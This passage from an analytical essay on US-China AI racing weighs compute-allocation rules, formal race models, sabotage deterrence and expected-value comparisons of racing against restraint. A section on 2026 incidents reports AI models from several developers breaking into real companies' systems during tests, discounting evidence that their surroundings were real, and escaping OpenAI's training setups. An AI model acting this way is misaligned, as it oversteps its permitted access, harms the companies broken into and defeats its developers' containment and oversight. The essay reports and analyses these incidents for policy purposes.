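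A third approach restricts how companies use their models or compute but lets research continue. One version would ban companies from using any model less than about nine months old to help with AI research. The public would get new models before the companies could use them to build better ones. Like Amodei's wait, the ban would slow progress most if AI were rapidly improving itself, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to oppose it. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and if the rule exempted safety research, a company could disguise capabilities work as safety work.

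The other version divides up compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Having to publish would discourage companies from passing off other work as safety research, since competitors would see the results. But China would see them too. A fixed division also gains most of its time early, when the models are less dangerous and there is less to learn from them.

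Parrack's estimates suggest that this division is too strict for a country that wants to keep its lead. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. That means research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Lifland and colleagues assume that the published safety work would improve capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute, so the American laboratory would in effect have 10% for capabilities. If the Chinese laboratory used half of its own compute for research, the American one would work at

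(3.5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.50)^0.51 ≈ 83%

of its speed and lose about a month of lead every six months. It could match its rival by using about 14% of its compute in this way. The calculation leaves out copying, which would slow China too.

American companies could also agree on limits among themselves before anyone approached China, but Leicht and Singer identify three obstacles. The companies have not agreed on whether to limit capabilities, compute or something else. Antitrust law may prevent them from coordinating, and most of the risk remains if one major developer refuses to join. OpenAI published its own call for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's November essay, but Parekh notes that it proposed no waiting period, enforcement or government role.

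A law would bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and a state can pass one without waiting for Congress. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. But an audit requirement does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and if AI is improving as quickly as Amodei believes, 2028 may be too late for the first audit.

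## Counting the costs of racing

Restraint may shrink the United States' lead, but racing has risks too, because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions. Researchers have built formal models of these races to work out how much safety the competitors would give up, and when they would slow down instead.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

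score = c − s

A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, no matter how careful the losers were.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, so the least careful one tends to win.

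Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ µ = 1/2, so s = µ ÷ 2e

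If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. A team that chose complete safety while the other stayed at one half would win only one race in eight.

The result changes when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the team behind would gain by lowering its own safety enough to overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases.

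| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity or raising µ always makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

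The public case resembles Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5 it can choose 0.6, so the same lead allows more safety when the rivals fear each other less. The percentages depend on the chosen values of µ and e and on the assumption that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, so they are not forecasts.

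### What later models change

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one country's performance is ahead of the other's by k, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × k))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if it is 10, and near certainty if it is 100. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Countries that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut their precautions drastically. Publishing how good each laboratory's unreleased models are would therefore probably help, except in a world where every month of lead counts.

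Safety research can also achieve less than it seems to, because developers with better safety methods may build riskier systems, just as drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that this can weaken or even reverse the benefit when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technology available. Suppose a new method cuts a model's risk from 20% to 10%. If the developer then builds a more powerful model with a risk of 18%, most of the benefit is lost.

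Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains when safety research reliably helps. Developers who already push performance as far as they can have no room to take more risk, so a safer method makes their systems safer. The group thinks safety research is very unlikely to increase risk overall in practice, because that would require quite restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of the benefit is more plausible, which weakens the case that published American safety methods would make Chinese models much safer.

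The country behind may be the more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a country close behind a bitter rival will take a chance on a risky technology, whereas one that is far behind, or less hostile, will wait until it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but together the two papers suggest that a slim American lead could tempt Chinese developers to take more risks than a large one would.

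Danger can also slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Both race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, which is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate risk, either outcome can be stable. Faster safety progress makes waiting more likely, and hidden capabilities make it less likely, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices.

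When each company would stop if the other did, the outcome depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suppose that a company suspects its rival may never stop. If trust is low, both continue until disaster strikes, but if it is high, they almost always stop. Faster monitoring can make outcomes worse before it makes them better, because it tempts each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

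*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a large enough advantage for the winner leads the players to race no matter how big the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen when one country's restraint doesn't make a disaster less likely, as in the RAND model.

### Races inside America and beyond it

Some of the hurry has nothing to do with China. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies with no foreign rival. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of that fall in risk,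 or 44% if the race starts with a 25% risk.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results show how competition works, not how likely a catastrophe is. The results still suggest that American companies would go too fast even if China had no AI industry. One company's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its competitors slow down only partly.

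On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, although the audits could still reduce the risk.

A rule for American companies alone could also make a catastrophe more likely worldwide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances. It adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that this country would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Gan tested two rules on the leader while the follower kept racing. One capped monthly risk, and the other delayed the use of new models in research. Both made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but made a catastrophe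 somewhere in the world more likely.

This is because both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that reserve compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. The risk from a late delay is a serious objection to Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, though it depends on China racing throughout. Chip controls would help, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

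### The 2026 incidents as evidence of haste

These models assume that faster development makes AI less safe. Some evidence for this comes from 2026, when AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that a Google model had broken into three companies.

Anthropic investigated four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, but found no attempt to conceal it.

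The investigators therefore found an engineering mistake and a flaw in the models' behaviour. Neither proves that the company was rushing, since careful organisations misconfigure computers too. The evidence of haste is more indirect. OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the internet only after two escapes, although isolating a dangerous experiment is an old precaution that the company could have taken earlier if it had accepted the delay.

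Similar failures at four competing companies within a few months also suggest a common cause. That cause could be competition, or all their models may have become good at hacking at about the same time. If internal records showed that managers had put off a known fix to meet a deadline, they would confirm that competition was the cause.

An accident can also delay a developer, as OpenAI's two pauses showed. If better isolation would have taken less time than the pauses did, skipping it slowed the company down.

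### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman begin *The Manhattan Trap* with two assumptions needed to justify a race to superintelligence. One is that the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

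If China understands what superintelligence would do, it will see an American project near completion as a threat to its existence. Attacking American data centres or chip factories might then look safer than waiting. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand the stakes, but then it would have nobody to race against. Keeping the project secret could also prevent an attack, but a project that needs enormous data centres and huge amounts of electricity is hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but in that case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

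Winning could also destroy what the winner wanted to protect. A system that could defeat any foreign army would give the few people in charge of it the same power over their own country, and courts and elections might not be able to restrain them. Because of this danger, and the danger that nobody could control the system, both governments should prefer that neither builds it.

Katzke and Futerman think this preference would be strong enough to hold despite a lot of mistrust. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

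The argument works best against people who hold both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It does not apply to people who want American companies to lead in chips, robots or market share, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The argument also does not justify one country stopping alone. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States builds superintelligence if it thinks China is likely enough to do so.

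Governments may also not share these assumptions. If Trump thinks the danger is a hoax and Xi does not expect superintelligence, neither has much reason to attack the other's data centres or to sign a treaty. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). If he is right, China has less reason to strike first, but America has less reason to race.

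### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of attack to keep the peace. If one country seems close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, they expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the training. If that failed, they could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

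Data centres would be difficult to defend. One above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. The closer a country came to a decisive lead, the more likely it would be to lose its project, so it would gain less from racing than it hoped. Slowing down would also be less risky, because the United States could threaten to disable a Chinese project that carried on.

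Hendrycks and colleagues do not favour a pause. They think armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that countries would break a treaty they could not verify. But they reject the view that the government should not even require tests, because China might win. They consider that position neither credible nor coherent on national security grounds.

The sabotage argument is weakened by the need to know when to strike. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a company whose AI is taking over its research looks much the same from outside as it did a month earlier. A government could strike too late to stop the project, or strike too early and risk starting a war over an ordinary commercial model. Current estimates of the American lead are far too vague to guide a decision to attack. Sabotage might also do no more than delay a rival that kept copies of its weights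 and code elsewhere.

Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats the race as a possible source of instability. The prospect of sabotage is thus a good reason not to seek dominance, but relying on sabotage instead of an agreement would be dangerous.

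### Whether talk of a race starts one

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level general abilities. Rendall and colleagues believe that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence and that Americans could provoke it into doing so. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied how technology companies promote the idea of an American race with China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three, argues more broadly that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

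Countries have raced before against rivals who were not close behind. American physicists hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount.

The usual reply is that China's ambitions do not depend on American rhetoric. In 2017, years before American politicians talked about superintelligence, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company has commercial reasons to do that whatever Washington says.

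This reply makes a convincing case that China wants to be strong in AI, but a less convincing one that its government is racing to superintelligence. The 2017 plan does not call for such a race, and Beijing's current targets mostly concern adoption. America's actions probably influence Chinese leaders more than its rhetoric does. Chip controls or a Manhattan Project for AI would give them a reason to hurry even if no American politician mentioned a race.

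The claim about rhetoric is plausible but unproven. It would gain support if Chinese plans began to name superintelligence as a national goal and officials cited American statements as the reason. People who think China hasn't decided whether to race have more reason to worry about such statements than people who think it is already racing.

### Weighing racing against restraint

An illustrative calculation shows how these costs compare with the risk of losing the lead. Give a future in which the United States leads a value of 1, a disaster 0 and a Chinese lead V. Suppose racing brings a 20% chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 90% chance that America leads. Restraint lowers these figures to 10% and 80%. The value of each choice is

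(1 − chance of disaster) × (chance of US lead + chance of Chinese lead × V)

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be bad, but better than a disaster, might set V at 0.3. Restraint then scores 0.774 and racing 0.744. If V is −0.5, a Chinese lead is worse than a disaster, and racing scores 0.68 to restraint's 0.63. Restraint and racing score the same when V is 0.

People have taken all of these positions. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which puts V above 0. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that V is below 0. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Chinese domination is exactly as bad as extinction, so V is 0.

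The break-even point changes a lot with the assumptions. In each row of the table, the number on the right is the break-even value of V, below which racing is better than restraint.

| Assumption that changes | Break-even V |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Restraint lowers the risk of disaster to 5% | −0.36 |
| Restraint lowers it only to 15% | 0.44 |
| Restraint does not lower it at all | 1 |
| Restraint leaves an 85% chance of leading | −0.82 |
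| Restraint leaves a 60% chance of leading | 0.64 |
| The risk is 2% with racing and 1% with restraint | 0.9 |

The claim that restraint would *only* help China implies that restraint removes no risk. If that is true, racing is better for anyone who prefers an American lead at all. Racing is also better for someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely, unless a Chinese lead would be almost as good as an American one. So two people can agree about China's behaviour and the size of the lead but still disagree about restraint, because they differ on V or on how much risk restraint removes.

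The risk of disaster has to include disasters that start in China. If American restraint removed ten percentage points of risk but a Chinese project that had caught up added eight, the total would fall only from 20% to 18%, and the break-even V would rise to 0.76. Lowering V to reflect Chinese recklessness as well would count that recklessness twice.

If American racing made China race harder, the comparison would shift the other way. Suppose this lowered America's chance of leading from 90% to 85% and raised the risk of disaster from 20% to 25%, while the figures for restraint stayed the same. Racing would then be better only if V were below about −1.2.

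Most proposed measures would change the chances by much less than ten points. Under the original figures for racing, if V is 0.3, each point off America's chance of leading must be offset by a cut of about 0.6 points in the risk of disaster. The required cut is 0.9 points if V is 0 and 1.4 points if V is −0.5. Someone with a V of 0.3 who puts the risk from racing at only 2% would need a similar cut for each point, but restraint could then remove at most two points of risk, so no measure that lowered the chance of leading by more than about 2.7 points could be worthwhile for that person.
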